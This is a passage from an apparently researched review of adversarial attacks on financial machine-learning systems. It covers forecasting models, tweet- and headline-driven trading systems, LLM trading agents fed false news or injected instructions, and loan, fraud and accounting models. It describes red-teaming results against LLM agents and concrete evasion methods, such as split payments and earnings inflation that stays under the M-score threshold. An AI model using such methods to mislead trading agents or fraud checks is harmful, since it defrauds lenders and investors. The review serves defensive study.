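The share-price models above each make one prediction. Many forecasters need a series of predictions, such as prices for each of the next ten days, and often get it by feeding each forecast back into the model as if it were data. One false value can then affect every forecast in the series.

Suppose a model predicts that each value will be 0.9 times the last. If an attacker raises the latest value by 1, the next forecast rises by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and the tenth by 0.35. The error shrinks at each step but adds about 5.9 to the sum of the ten forecasts. With a factor of 1.1, the error would grow to 2.6 by the tenth step and add about 17.5 to the sum.

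Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out the best attack on autoregressive models, which predict the next value as a weighted sum of the most recent ones. In their example, the forecast is 0.5 times the last value minus 0.6 times the one before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the model forecasts 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. If an attacker reports 3 for Tuesday instead, the forecasts become 0.9, −1.35 and −1.215. Friday's forecast moves almost as far as Wednesday's, but in the opposite direction.

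The attacker chooses changes δ to the recent values so as to

minimise ‖forecasts(x + δ) − t‖² within the budget

where t is the path the attacker would like the model to predict. Every forecast is a linear function of the inputs, so a standard program can find the exact optimum. Some paths are out of reach whatever the budget. An attacker who wanted forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 could get the first two, but the model would then have to forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 for Friday. An outsider may not even need access to the model. Someone who saw the three original forecasts, and knew Tuesday's value and that the model uses two past values, could solve for both weights.

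Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on US natural gas prices from 2014, with a model that used five past values to forecast the next ten days. One attacker wanted the forecast to have spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size on those days. Both could only raise past values, by at most 0.1 in total. The first attacker produced both spikes nearly as well as the model allowed. The second largely produced the dip on the tenth day but not the one on the fifth. Raising a past value can lower a forecast if that value has a negative weight, as Monday's does in the example, but an attacker who has to rely on negative weights has fewer options.

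This attack is evasion, although the paper's title calls it poisoning, because the attacker changes only the model's inputs at forecast time and leaves the model itself unchanged. The same confusion still appears in *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI that lists bounded changes to the inputs of autoregressive forecasters among attacks on training.

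Alfeld and colleagues let their attacker see all the recent values before changing any of them, which suits a company that falsifies its past accounts. An attacker on a live market has to act day by day. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) treats this as a control problem, in which the attacker intervenes in the process that generates the data and tries to steer the forecasts with as little intervention as possible. In the black-box version, the attacker first has to estimate how the system behaves.

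Feedback also matters in newer designs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analysed Spacetime, a network that keeps an internal state and generates its own future inputs. They proved that, in a simplified linear version, an unstable feedback loop (the network equivalent of a factor above 1) makes the bound on the error an attacker can cause grow exponentially with the number of steps forecast.

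The effect of a false input on a financial forecast depends on what the model forecasts. Daily returns have little relation to the previous day's, so a sensible model gives them small weights, and a false return would have almost no effect after a step or two. Tomorrow's price, however, is usually close to today's, so a model of price levels gives the latest price a weight near 1. One false closing price then shifts the whole forecast path by about the size of the error.

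### One price in many windows

A model that forecasts every day uses overlapping stretches of data. If it uses the last three prices, Wednesday's price is the newest input on Wednesday, the middle one on Thursday and the oldest on Friday. An attacker who plans each day's attack separately might want to raise that price by 1 for Wednesday's forecast and lower it by 1 for Thursday's. But the data feed delivers the price only once. To make both changes, the attacker would have to rewrite stored data between forecasts, and simply comparing the two copies would expose the attack.

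*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) therefore requires any change to a value to be the same in every window that contains it. The method computes the gradient for each window, adds the gradients for the same moment, and moves that moment's value in the direction of the sum. If raising Wednesday's price increases the loss at rates of 0.5 and 0.1 in two windows and reduces it at a rate of 0.2 in the third, the sum is 0.4, so the attacker raises the price.

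The tests covered four recent forecasting networks, each of which read 96 past values and predicted the next 96. The attacker could change each value by up to 10%. The table gives the average rise in mean squared error.

| Data | Best of eight earlier methods | Su and colleagues' method | Their method, computed on a different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
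| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The earlier methods produce conflicting changes for the same moment, and Su and colleagues resolved the conflicts by picking one of the values at random. This crude fix probably makes the table exaggerate the new method's advantage. The more useful result is that most of the damage was modest once the attack had to be consistent, even with a generous 10% budget. The attacker also had the correct future values and could account for later windows, neither of which would be possible in a live attack.

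The same problem affects the share-price experiments. Nehemya and colleagues used a fixed perturbation pattern 25 minutes long. If a program makes a new forecast every minute, a given price is the last in one window, the second-last in the next, and so on, and the pattern requires a different change to that price each time. They tested windows one at a time, so their results show that an attacker can control a single forecast, but don't show that an attacker can control consecutive ones. The one-minute order sequences of Goldblum and colleagues have the same limitation.

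### Bending the trend without raising the error

An attacker who wants to profit from a forecast usually cares more about its direction than its error. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, tested attacks meant to change the slope of a forecast. The model was N-HiTS, a neural network that used 100 days of prices and related features to predict the next 20 days. The data were daily prices of S&P 500 companies from May 2015 to May 2025. Luszczynski altered one 300-day price series for each company and recomputed the moving averages and other features from it, so overlapping windows stayed consistent.

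No price could change by more than 2% of the share's median price. The table gives averages over the test companies. The slope is the daily change between the two ends of the combined forecast.

| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 |
| Repeated gradient steps to raise the error | 3.38 | 0.035 |
| Slope attack, upwards | 2.26 | 0.068 |
| Slope attack, downwards | 2.23 | 0.000 |

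The ordinary attack raised the error by more than half but barely affected the slope. The slope attack either doubled or removed the predicted rise, while increasing the error by about 5% at most. A firm that monitored only its model's average error would have little reason to suspect the slope attack. Even with a budget of 0.5%, the upward attack increased the slope by 30%.

Luszczynski also trained a small neural network to tell altered series from real ones. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence that the attack is hard to detect than it seems, because a poor detector would get the same score on an obvious attack. A 2% price change is also larger than many ordinary daily moves. The attacker had full access to the model and, as in most of these experiments, could see the later prices when altering the early ones.

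Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, instead adapted Carlini and Wagner's method to push forecasts towards a complete path chosen by the attacker. They added a loss term that compares series by their frequencies, meaning their slow and fast cycles. On weather data, the attack reduced the average distance between the PatchTST network's forecasts and the attacker's path from 0.216 to 0.086. Repeated gradient steps reduced it to 0.125, and Carlini and Wagner's method without the frequency term reduced it to 0.093, so most of the gain came from the original method.

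The choice of target makes the harm hard to judge. The attacker's target path was the true future with every value raised by 10% of its size. Pulling a forecast towards a path so close to the truth may sometimes make the forecast more accurate.

### When to attack, and how to avoid an alarm

Changing every value in a series takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) proposed attacking fewer than 10% of time steps, chosen as the data arrive. The model under attack predicted household electricity use a minute ahead and gave a range for each forecast. The attacker altered the data when that range was wider than it had been for most of the recent past. At those time steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times what a non-selective attack produced.

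Tokgoz and colleagues say their method picks moments when the model is confident, but a wide range indicates low confidence. Many of the attacks also fell at times of peak demand, when electricity use is hard to predict, and the forecaster would have made larger errors then even without an attack. Because the comparison does not subtract those errors, the factor of 2.42 does not measure how much harm the timing added.

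Anand and Pappas let the attacker change the data in any way that does not trigger an alarm. Their detector raises the alarm when an incoming value is too far from what the model had forecast for that moment. This seems a better description of a trading firm's data checks than a fixed limit on how much each price can be changed.

They also found an attack that needs neither the model nor its gradient. The attacker multiplies the recent history by a single factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. Choosing this factor requires knowing the true future values. On three public datasets, the attack caused at least a third more error than a gradient attack did. On one of them, daily US births, it raised the average error from 379 to 922. But the gradient attack was a very weak comparison there, since it raised the error by less than 1.

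Large pretrained models can be vulnerable too. Anand and Pappas cite a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues on large language models used for forecasting. The attack works by querying the model and needs no gradients, so it would suit someone who can use a commercial forecasting service but has no access to the model's internals.

All these experiments from 2025 and 2026, except Luszczynski's, used data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. Those series have strong daily or seasonal cycles, which a model can still use to make predictions when a few values are false. Share returns have no such reliable pattern, so the same attacks might reverse more forecasts of whether a share will rise or fall, while adding little to an error that is already large.

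## What happens to trading systems that read news and social media?

False or altered text can change what a news-reading trading system buys and sells, and the attacker may need only an account that can post. How often this works depends on the text, the system's design and how the experimenters define success.

### From a headline to an order

Many systems first turn text into a number. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built one from published designs. A language model decides which company a headline is about, and FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, scores its tone from −1 (bad for the share) to +1. The program averages each company's scores for the day, averages again over seven days, and adds a price forecast:

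signal = *w*₁ × (forecast price change) + *w*₂ × (seven-day tone)

The program buys if the signal is above a threshold and sells short, betting that the price will fall, if the signal is equally far below zero. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, the system returned 19.2% with news and 7.9% with prices alone. Other models skip the tone score and learn to predict whether a share will rise or fall directly from past tweets and prices.

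Newer systems leave the whole decision to an LLM agent. The agent that Wang and Saxena attacked receives prices, technical indicators, its current position, its cash and the news in a single prompt. It replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to close the trade. Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed.

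### One changed word in a tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that predict price direction from tweets. Their attacker can't edit other people's tweets but can repost one with a word changed, so the model reads the altered copy alongside the original. In their example, a tweet about the mining company BHP says details of a planned spin-off should be "filled in" on Tuesday. Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" switched the forecast from up to down.

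The attacker has to pick a tweet, a word in it and a near-synonym to replace that word. Xie and colleagues treated these yes-or-no choices as fractions during the search so that they could use the model's gradient to guide it. On data for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, adding one tweet with one changed word reversed 12% to 20% of forecasts, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. Allowing more tweets or more changed words made the attack only slightly more effective.

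These rates cover only forecasts that were right before the attack. An attacker who didn't know the outcomes would also correct some wrong forecasts, so reversing 17% of all forecasts would lower an accuracy of 60% only to about 57%. The trading simulation probably has the same bias. Over about two years, the attack cost a $10,000 portfolio an extra $3,200, though the portfolio seems to have lost a quarter of its value even without the attack.

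In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, Dakuo Wang, one of the paper's authors, says that a manipulator doesn't "need access to an investor's model or data", but the experiment gives little support for this claim. The search used the model's own gradient, which an outsider would have to approximate with a surrogate model. The attack also changed only simulated trades and did not move any real price.

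### Headlines that look unchanged

Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in ways a human reader would not see. One alteration disguised the company's name so that the program failed to match the headline to a share. The other added text, readable only by the program, that made the news sound bad. The attacker could alter one company's headlines on one day in the 14 months, and the researchers simulated every combination of company and day that had news.

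With FinBERT, the disguise worked on 99% of headlines and lowered the 14-month return by 3.7 percentage points on average. The hidden text reversed the tone of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.2 points. On 1 August 2024, for example, it lowered the average tone of Nvidia's headlines from about +0.5 to −0.9, enough to lower the seven-day average by 0.2.

Manipulating Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 cut the return over 14 months by 17.7 percentage points. This is the paper's worst case and the source of its best-known figure, which is given as a cut of up to 17.7 points in annual returns. Disguising Nvidia's name one day later raised the return by 4.6 points.

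Even the averages look too large. News added 11.3 points to the return over 14 months and ten companies, yet losing one company's headlines for one day supposedly lowered it by a third of that amount. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision alters how the system uses its money afterwards. If so, almost any disturbance could move the final return, and the unattacked run may have been lucky. They don't report comparing the attack with a harmless disturbance, such as delaying one trade by a day. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that, even without an attack, two runs of the same LLM agent that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

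Results varied widely by language model. OpenAI's o3 still matched 88% of the disguised headlines to the right company, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and 1% for FinBERT. Returns changed, up or down, by an average of 0.5 points for o3, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for FinBERT.

Ordinary text cleaning also helps. A filter that restored the disguised characters stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Other disguises would need different rules. Of four popular programs for collecting web text, only one removed hidden text and none corrected look-alike characters by default.

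### Invented news

Wang and Saxena studied a simpler attack, in which the attacker posts a false story where anyone can see it. They wrote 62 short templates and tested them on 15 US stocks in about 10,000 trading decisions, mostly with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. In the main comparison, false information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for injected instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its rules.

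| Type of false information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 51% |

Two templates, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. The arrest template still changed the decision on three stocks when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines to the feed, though none of those headlines contradicted it. Stories about a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

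The effect depended heavily on the agent's original plan. Fake indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold and 12% when it had planned to buy, presumably because real indicators in the prompt already supported buying. False events changed 69% of planned holds and 100% of planned buys.

In a separate test, attacks changed 58% of the agent's decisions when it owned no shares and none when it owned shares. The agent was already going to sell any shares it held, at a profit or a loss, so a false story meant to make it sell did not change its decision. The zero is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe from attacks.

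Controlling a system's trading decisions also didn't always cause losses. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of daily attacks on six stocks, starting with $10,000. False good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one share rose strongly, and false bad news cost the victim $309.

### What the success rate includes

Any change from the baseline decision counts as a success, so random variation between runs could inflate the success rate. Wang and Saxena reran the agent 150 times with no attack, and no decision changed. Random variation therefore can't explain the 62%.

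They did not add a harmless headline as a control, and harmless text can also change forecasts. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested programs that search the news and estimate the probability of events, using 500 questions with known outcomes. Rerunning one program without changes moved 12% of its forecasts across the 50% line. Adding five neutral articles moved 17% to 32%, depending on the program and the direction, and adding five false ones moved about 70%. Neutral text would therefore account for a fair part of the attack's apparent success.

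Wang and Saxena also tested injected instructions and news about the wrong company, which can substitute for the missing control because they are also added text. These changed few decisions overall, but the results differed widely between stocks. Injected instructions changed no decisions on Apple and 52% on Amazon, where false information changed 87%. The Amazon decision may simply have been easy to change.

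The main comparison also used only one trading day, so its 6,750 attacked runs repeat the same 15 market situations. The agent planned to hold Amazon and Tesla shares on that day, but it planned to buy them on the date used in another test.

In a second set of 990 runs, which imitated specific kinds of market event, 87% of the changed decisions were the ones the attacker wanted. The exception was vague stories about market mood, for which the share was 52%.

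### Which models and which arrangements?

Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Wang and Saxena argue that small investors would use such a model because it is fast and cheap. They also tried selected strong attacks on other models. The first column of results covers five attacks on five stocks, and the other two cover twelve attacks on three stocks. "Labelled" means that the false item came last, under a heading that marked it as adversarial, and "unlabelled" means that it came first, as an ordinary headline.

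| Model | Five attacks, labelled | Twelve attacks, labelled | Twelve attacks, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0% | 46% |

Claude apparently scored zero because the attacks were labelled, so a benchmark that labels its attacks can make a cautious model look immune. The main 62% figure also comes from labelled attacks and may be too low for an ordinary feed.

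The two false events did not change GPT-5's decisions on the stocks where it had planned no trade, but they changed its decisions on the other three 33% to 100% of the time. A larger model can detect that a fake indicator contradicts the real ones in its prompt, as GPT-4o did every time, but nothing in the prompt contradicts a false report of an arrest.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Wang tested newer agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only on genuine news. Those two agents sold 31.4% of the shares they held after a bad headline, and 31.2% when he hid the headlines. In Wang (2026), *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, a Gemini-based agent bought 96% of the shares that had fallen at least 3% on bad news. An attacker might therefore fail to make such an agent sell. But most of these headlines were less dramatic than an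 arrest, and good news did make the agents more likely to buy, so the results don't show that newer agents would resist a false story.

Wang and Saxena split the work between several agents and tested five attacks on eight stocks. How the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. The last column compares each arrangement's decisions under attack with its decisions without an attack.

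| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's decision | Changed from its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% | 84% |

The false story remained in the intermediate agents' reports in every arrangement. With an aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not act. In the debate, the analysts persuaded one another until they appeared to agree.

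The 10% result is promising, but Wang and Saxena never tested the aggregator on a true report of an arrest. They put its false-positive rate at about zero because it did not intervene on ordinary trading days, though a system that ignored all dramatic news would get the same rate.

### Is it a mistake to believe the news?

A changed answer is clearly a model error when the altered input looks the same to a person, as in attacks on images. The disguised company names come close to that standard, since a person would still read the same headline. Xie and colleagues' synonyms meet it a little less well, because "exercised in on Tuesday" is not good English, but the altered tweet gives an investor no new reason to sell. The effects of number formats and competitor order on pricing agents are also model errors of this kind.

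An investor who trusted the feed might well sell too after reading a false report of an arrest, as many did after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. The agent is instructed to use the news, and selling is a reasonable response to what it has read. The 62% therefore mostly measures how much the agent relies on its feed. That reliance is a security problem, but making the model less sensitive to small changes in wording wouldn't fix it.

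*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small edits to real news that changed what it implied, such as altering a figure, a date or a cause. On Bitcoin data, the attack changed 26.7% of an agent's decisions. It also rewrote the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do.

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. However, they tested only one template and one stock, with five runs for each wording. One of the deleted phrases also referred to a trading halt, a fact that a trader could check, so the edits removed some content as well as signs of credibility.

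Even if the result holds up, giving less weight to an unsourced rumour is sensible, but anyone can add a source's name to a false story. Lu and Zhang found that their forecasting programs did not give less weight to weaker sources. False articles moved one program's probabilities by an average of 0.215 when attributed to a major news agency and 0.212 when attributed to an obscure website. Both findings can be right, because Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, whereas Wang and Saxena changed words in the story itself.

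### Checking where a story came from

The simplest source check is a list of approved publishers. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection, false articles from unknown sites moved 14% of forecasts across the 50% line, about the same as rerunning the forecasts without any changes, and accuracy on clean news didn't fall. When they put approved names on the same articles, the figure went back up to 77%. Publisher checks therefore need something an attacker can't forge, such as a cryptographically signed feed. Even a signed feed wouldn't help if someone took over a real outlet's account.

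Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the company itself has confirmed, for example in a regulatory filing, but this rule would also exclude true reports that appear before the company confirms them. Rizvani and colleagues ask news vendors to record the source and retrieval time of each headline, which would help investigators after an attack but wouldn't stop one. Few trading agents keep comparable records. Of the systems that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews at this stage of the process, only one logs the steps from evidence to trade.

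### Waiting for a second report

Cross-checking between outlets works only if the outlets are independent. Posts that each cited several invented sources changed 62% of decisions in the main test, and an attacker can publish under many names. Lu and Zhang tried a defence in which the program makes a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and takes the median. With one false article, 18% of the final forecasts crossed the threshold. This rose to 52% with five false articles, which supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts used to calculate each median.

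A stricter relevance filter made the problem worse. The false articles were written for the question, so their relevance scores averaged 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for real articles. A program that kept at most five articles kept an average of 3.7 false ones, while one that kept up to ten kept 4.1.

Wang's benchmark marks a story as confirmed when it appears in a regulatory filing, a company release or two independent outlets. That is closer to what a trading firm needs, but nobody has tested it against false stories.

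The usual objection to cross-checking is that it takes time, and Wang and Saxena argue that the advantage from news disappears within seconds or minutes. For large US companies, that advantage may be small. Wang's agents earned about as much without headlines as with them, and trading within minutes of a headline brought no measurable gain, although his minute-by-minute data covered only a few weeks. Waiting could reduce profits more with smaller companies. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4's headline scores predicted further price moves, especially for small companies and bad news.

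### Limiting the size of a trade

A limit on position size reduces the money at risk even when every check on the story has failed. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each false story that told the agent to buy led it to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. If the broker's software capped trades based on an unconfirmed story at 5% of buying power, the agent could commit at most $1,000. The attack's success rate would barely change, because 95% of the successful attacks changed the action itself and not just the number of shares.

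Wang and Saxena propose such a limit but did not measure its effect. Agents seem able to follow simple rules about exposure. When Wang told an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its average share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. That test involved no attacker, and a limit in the broker's software would be safer than one in the prompt, because false text can't change a rule enforced by ordinary code.

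Limiting how much an agent can trade on unconfirmed stories also makes it trade less on true ones until it can confirm them. A limit on each account doesn't stop many agents from trading on the same post. If 10,000 agents each bought $1,000 of the same stock, they would still place $10 million of orders in the direction the attacker chose.

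## How far can real attackers alter the data that financial models read?

A real attacker usually controls only part of the input. Borrowers can overstate their income on a loan form, but they can't edit their credit bureau records. Some of the fields they can change must agree with other fields, the lender may check their answers, and they must gain more from the lie than they lose by it. Most laboratory attacks ignore at least one of these limits. Researchers who include the limits in their attacks find that they protect some financial models well and others hardly at all.

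### Fields that are locked, linked or calculated

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a set of standard tests for loan and fraud models, let a borrower influence the loan amount, income, purpose and length of the loan. They lock credit-bureau records and the lender's own risk scores. Some fields are also linked by arithmetic. If *L* is the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months, then

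monthly instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to $9,000, the instalment must also fall, to $298.93. If the attacker leaves it at $332.14, the lender's software can reject the record before the model reads it.

In card fraud, the attacker often can't set the model's inputs directly. Attackers change raw data, while the model reads features calculated from it, as researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai note in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. In the earlier fraud model, the flagged payment scored 0.2, with weights of 2 for payment size and 0.5 for recent payments. A thief can't make the account older but can split the payment in two. The first half gets through if its size feature is more than 0.1 below the original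 payment's. The first half then counts as a recent payment when the second arrives. If that adds 0.25 to the recent-payments feature, the score rises by 0.125, and the second half gets through only if its size feature is more than 0.1625 below the original payment's.

Kireev et al. (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data Through Cost and Utility Awareness* that for tabular data, the cost of a change can matter more than whether anyone would notice it. That cost can include the risk of being checked. If a lie would gain the borrower *G*, the lender checks a share *q* of applications, and being caught costs the borrower *C*, the lie pays on average only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qC*. If the lender checks one application in four, the lie pays only if being caught costs less than three times the gain.

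### Loan applications that obey the rules

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on five neural network designs trained on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. The attacks could not change 19 features that the lender controls, and an attack counted as a failure if the altered record broke a rule. The table shows how many of the loans that went bad each model rejected.

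| Design | No attack | Attack that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |

A lender would see little difference between the five models on ordinary data. STG learns to ignore some of its features, which may give an attacker fewer features to exploit. The rules alone gave the other four models almost no protection.

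FraudBench shows how much the result depends on when the experimenter applies the rules. Its first method lets the attack change any field by up to 0.1 standard deviations and discards invalid records afterwards. The second repairs the record after every step of the search, for example by recalculating the instalment. The third also locks the fields an attacker couldn't change. The table gives the number of valid records whose prediction flipped, averaged over three runs on a neural network.

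| Data | Records tested (approx.) | Invalid records discarded | Records repaired during the search | Repaired, with fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card payments | 11,800 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 25,900 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The first method flipped thousands of predictions, but nearly always with records that broke a rule. A search that respected the rules found many valid records that also flipped predictions. A lender who used only the first method would wrongly conclude that the loan model was almost impossible to fool.

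Surprisingly, locking fields helped the attacker on the loan data. The attack flipped about 2,830 predictions with or without the locks, but without them about a quarter of the altered records were invalid. This is probably because the repair step fixed only the instalment. The attack could still break other rules, for instance by giving a borrower more open accounts than total accounts, and locking the credit-bureau fields prevented that.

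For online card payments, locking fields removed nearly all the valid flips. Zeng, Bi and colleagues explain that the payment model relies mostly on information the attacker doesn't control, whereas the loan model relies heavily on what borrowers report about themselves. This seems to be the most useful finding for a lender, because it suggests a way to check a model without attack software, by measuring how much of its accuracy comes from fields that applicants fill in.

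The counts still don't estimate real fraud, partly because they include predictions flipped toward higher risk, which don't benefit a borrower. The tests also leave out some of the easiest changes to make, because the cap of 0.1 rules out any change of category. Switching from Visa to Mastercard, for example, changes two columns by 1 each. Many lenders use decision trees instead of neural networks, and trees may be harder to attack. In a black-box test that used the loan data but did not enforce the rules, the attack flipped about 290 predictions by a tree model and about 2,800 by the neural network.

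Neither benchmark accounts for lenders checking income, for example by asking for payslips. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, acknowledges that its attacks don't fully capture the checks and incentives that shape real borrower fraud.

### Purchases added to a bank record

Bank customers can add new transactions to their records but can't change past ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of added transactions on neural networks that read a customer's purchases in order, each with an amount and a code for the type of shop. The networks predicted the customer's age group, or whether the customer would leave the bank or default on a loan. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a surrogate model on a separate set of customers and used its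 gradient to choose which purchases to add at the end of the record.

Fursov and colleagues describe their main measure as the share of predictions that are still correct after the attack, but their formula gives the share that are unchanged. Their other figures mostly fit the formula, so the flip rates below are one minus that measure.

| Prediction | Purchases added | Surrogate of the same design | Surrogate of a different design | Full access to the model |
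|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 81% | 20% | 95% |
| Client leaving | 4 | 54% | 57% | 65% |
| Loan default | 6 | 56% | 36% | 86% |

The column for a different design also uses a different target network, which may explain why the rate sometimes goes up. The result for default prediction is the most relevant to lenders. Six purchases, in records that average 268 transactions, changed more than half of the predictions. But the attack pushed every client's prediction away from the correct answer, so some of those changes made reliable borrowers look like defaulters. The main results also lack a control in which clients make a few ordinary purchases at random.

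Fursov and colleagues say that changing no more than two transactions on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Only one result in the main black-box table supports this claim, a rate of 88% on the second age dataset. Zeng and colleagues repeat a similar figure in their survey *When AI Meets Wall Street*.

The attack can be inexpensive. On the first age dataset, adding a single purchase flipped 91% of predictions when the amount was capped at 300 and 96% when the cap was 100,000. These rates are so high that the attacker probably had full access to the model. The small difference between them suggests that the type of shop mattered more than the amount, at least for predicting age. A model that predicts default may depend more on amounts.

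Detection is a bigger obstacle. A network trained to recognise the attacks was right 97% to 100% of the time when the attacker could only add purchases. The gradient method kept adding purchases from the same few types of shop, and on the first age dataset only 11% of them were of a type already in the client's record. The hardest attack to detect replaced past transactions with plausible ones, and the detector was right only 42% to 66% of the time against it. A customer can't carry out that attack, but someone inside the bank might be able to.

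Pandey, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Financial Models*, trained a network to find a small set of fields that, if changed, are enough to fool a fraud-detection model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the network tended to pick moderately important fields, which affect the prediction but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. Limiting two black-box attacks to those fields cut the number of queries by about 75% and the time by half. One of the two datasets consists almost entirely of anonymised combinations of the original fields, so it is unclear whether a real attacker could change the fields the network picked there.

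### Accounts that have to balance

Company accounts are an unusual case because the attacker, a listed US company, writes its own annual report and can often look up the formulas that investors and regulators apply to it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) studied a company that wants to report higher earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a widely used fraud indicator. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios, and a value above −1.78 suggests that the company has manipulated its earnings.

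The two goals conflict. Suppose a company has assets and sales of $100 million each, unpaid customer bills of $20 million, profit equal to its cash flow, and an M-score of −2.5, and that last year's figures were the same. If it invents $10 million of sales, no cash arrives, so it has to record another $10 million of unpaid bills. Profit rises, but the ratio of unpaid bills to sales also rises from 0.20 to 0.27, which adds 0.33 to the M-score. The new gap between profit and cash flow adds another 0.43. The other six ratios have much less effect, and the score ends up at about −1.74, just over the threshold.

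Raff and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to list changes that occur in real frauds, such as inventing sales, moving costs between categories and reporting short-term debt as long-term. After each change, their program updated every total that depended on it. At each step, the search gave the most weight to whichever goal was lagging. The researchers tested the program on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud.

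The search achieved both goals in 49% of cases when no item could change by more than 5%, and in 66% when the limit was 20%. The balancing rules were more effective against a search that aimed only at higher earnings, which achieved both goals in 9% to 13% of cases.

The size of the gain is less clear. According to the abstract, companies could inflate earnings by 100% to 200% in about half of cases, but the average increases in the results are 33% to 58%. Both sets of percentages are calculated by dividing the change in earnings by the average size of the old and new figures, so any company that turns a loss into a profit scores exactly 200%, even if it goes from losing $1 a share to earning one cent. A manipulation also counted as a success if it lowered the M-score, even if the score stayed above the threshold.

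A regulator can make the attack harder by using a second formula that the company doesn't expect. Under the 20% limit, 37% of the altered reports raised earnings and improved both fraud scores when the search considered only the M-score, compared with 62% when it considered both. The experiment didn't include an auditor, who might ask to see the invoices for the invented sales.

### Fake orders and a false tweet

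Market manipulators misled other traders' programs long before anyone computed an attack on an order book. Spoofers place fake orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned this on US futures markets, while more general rules against manipulation cover shares.

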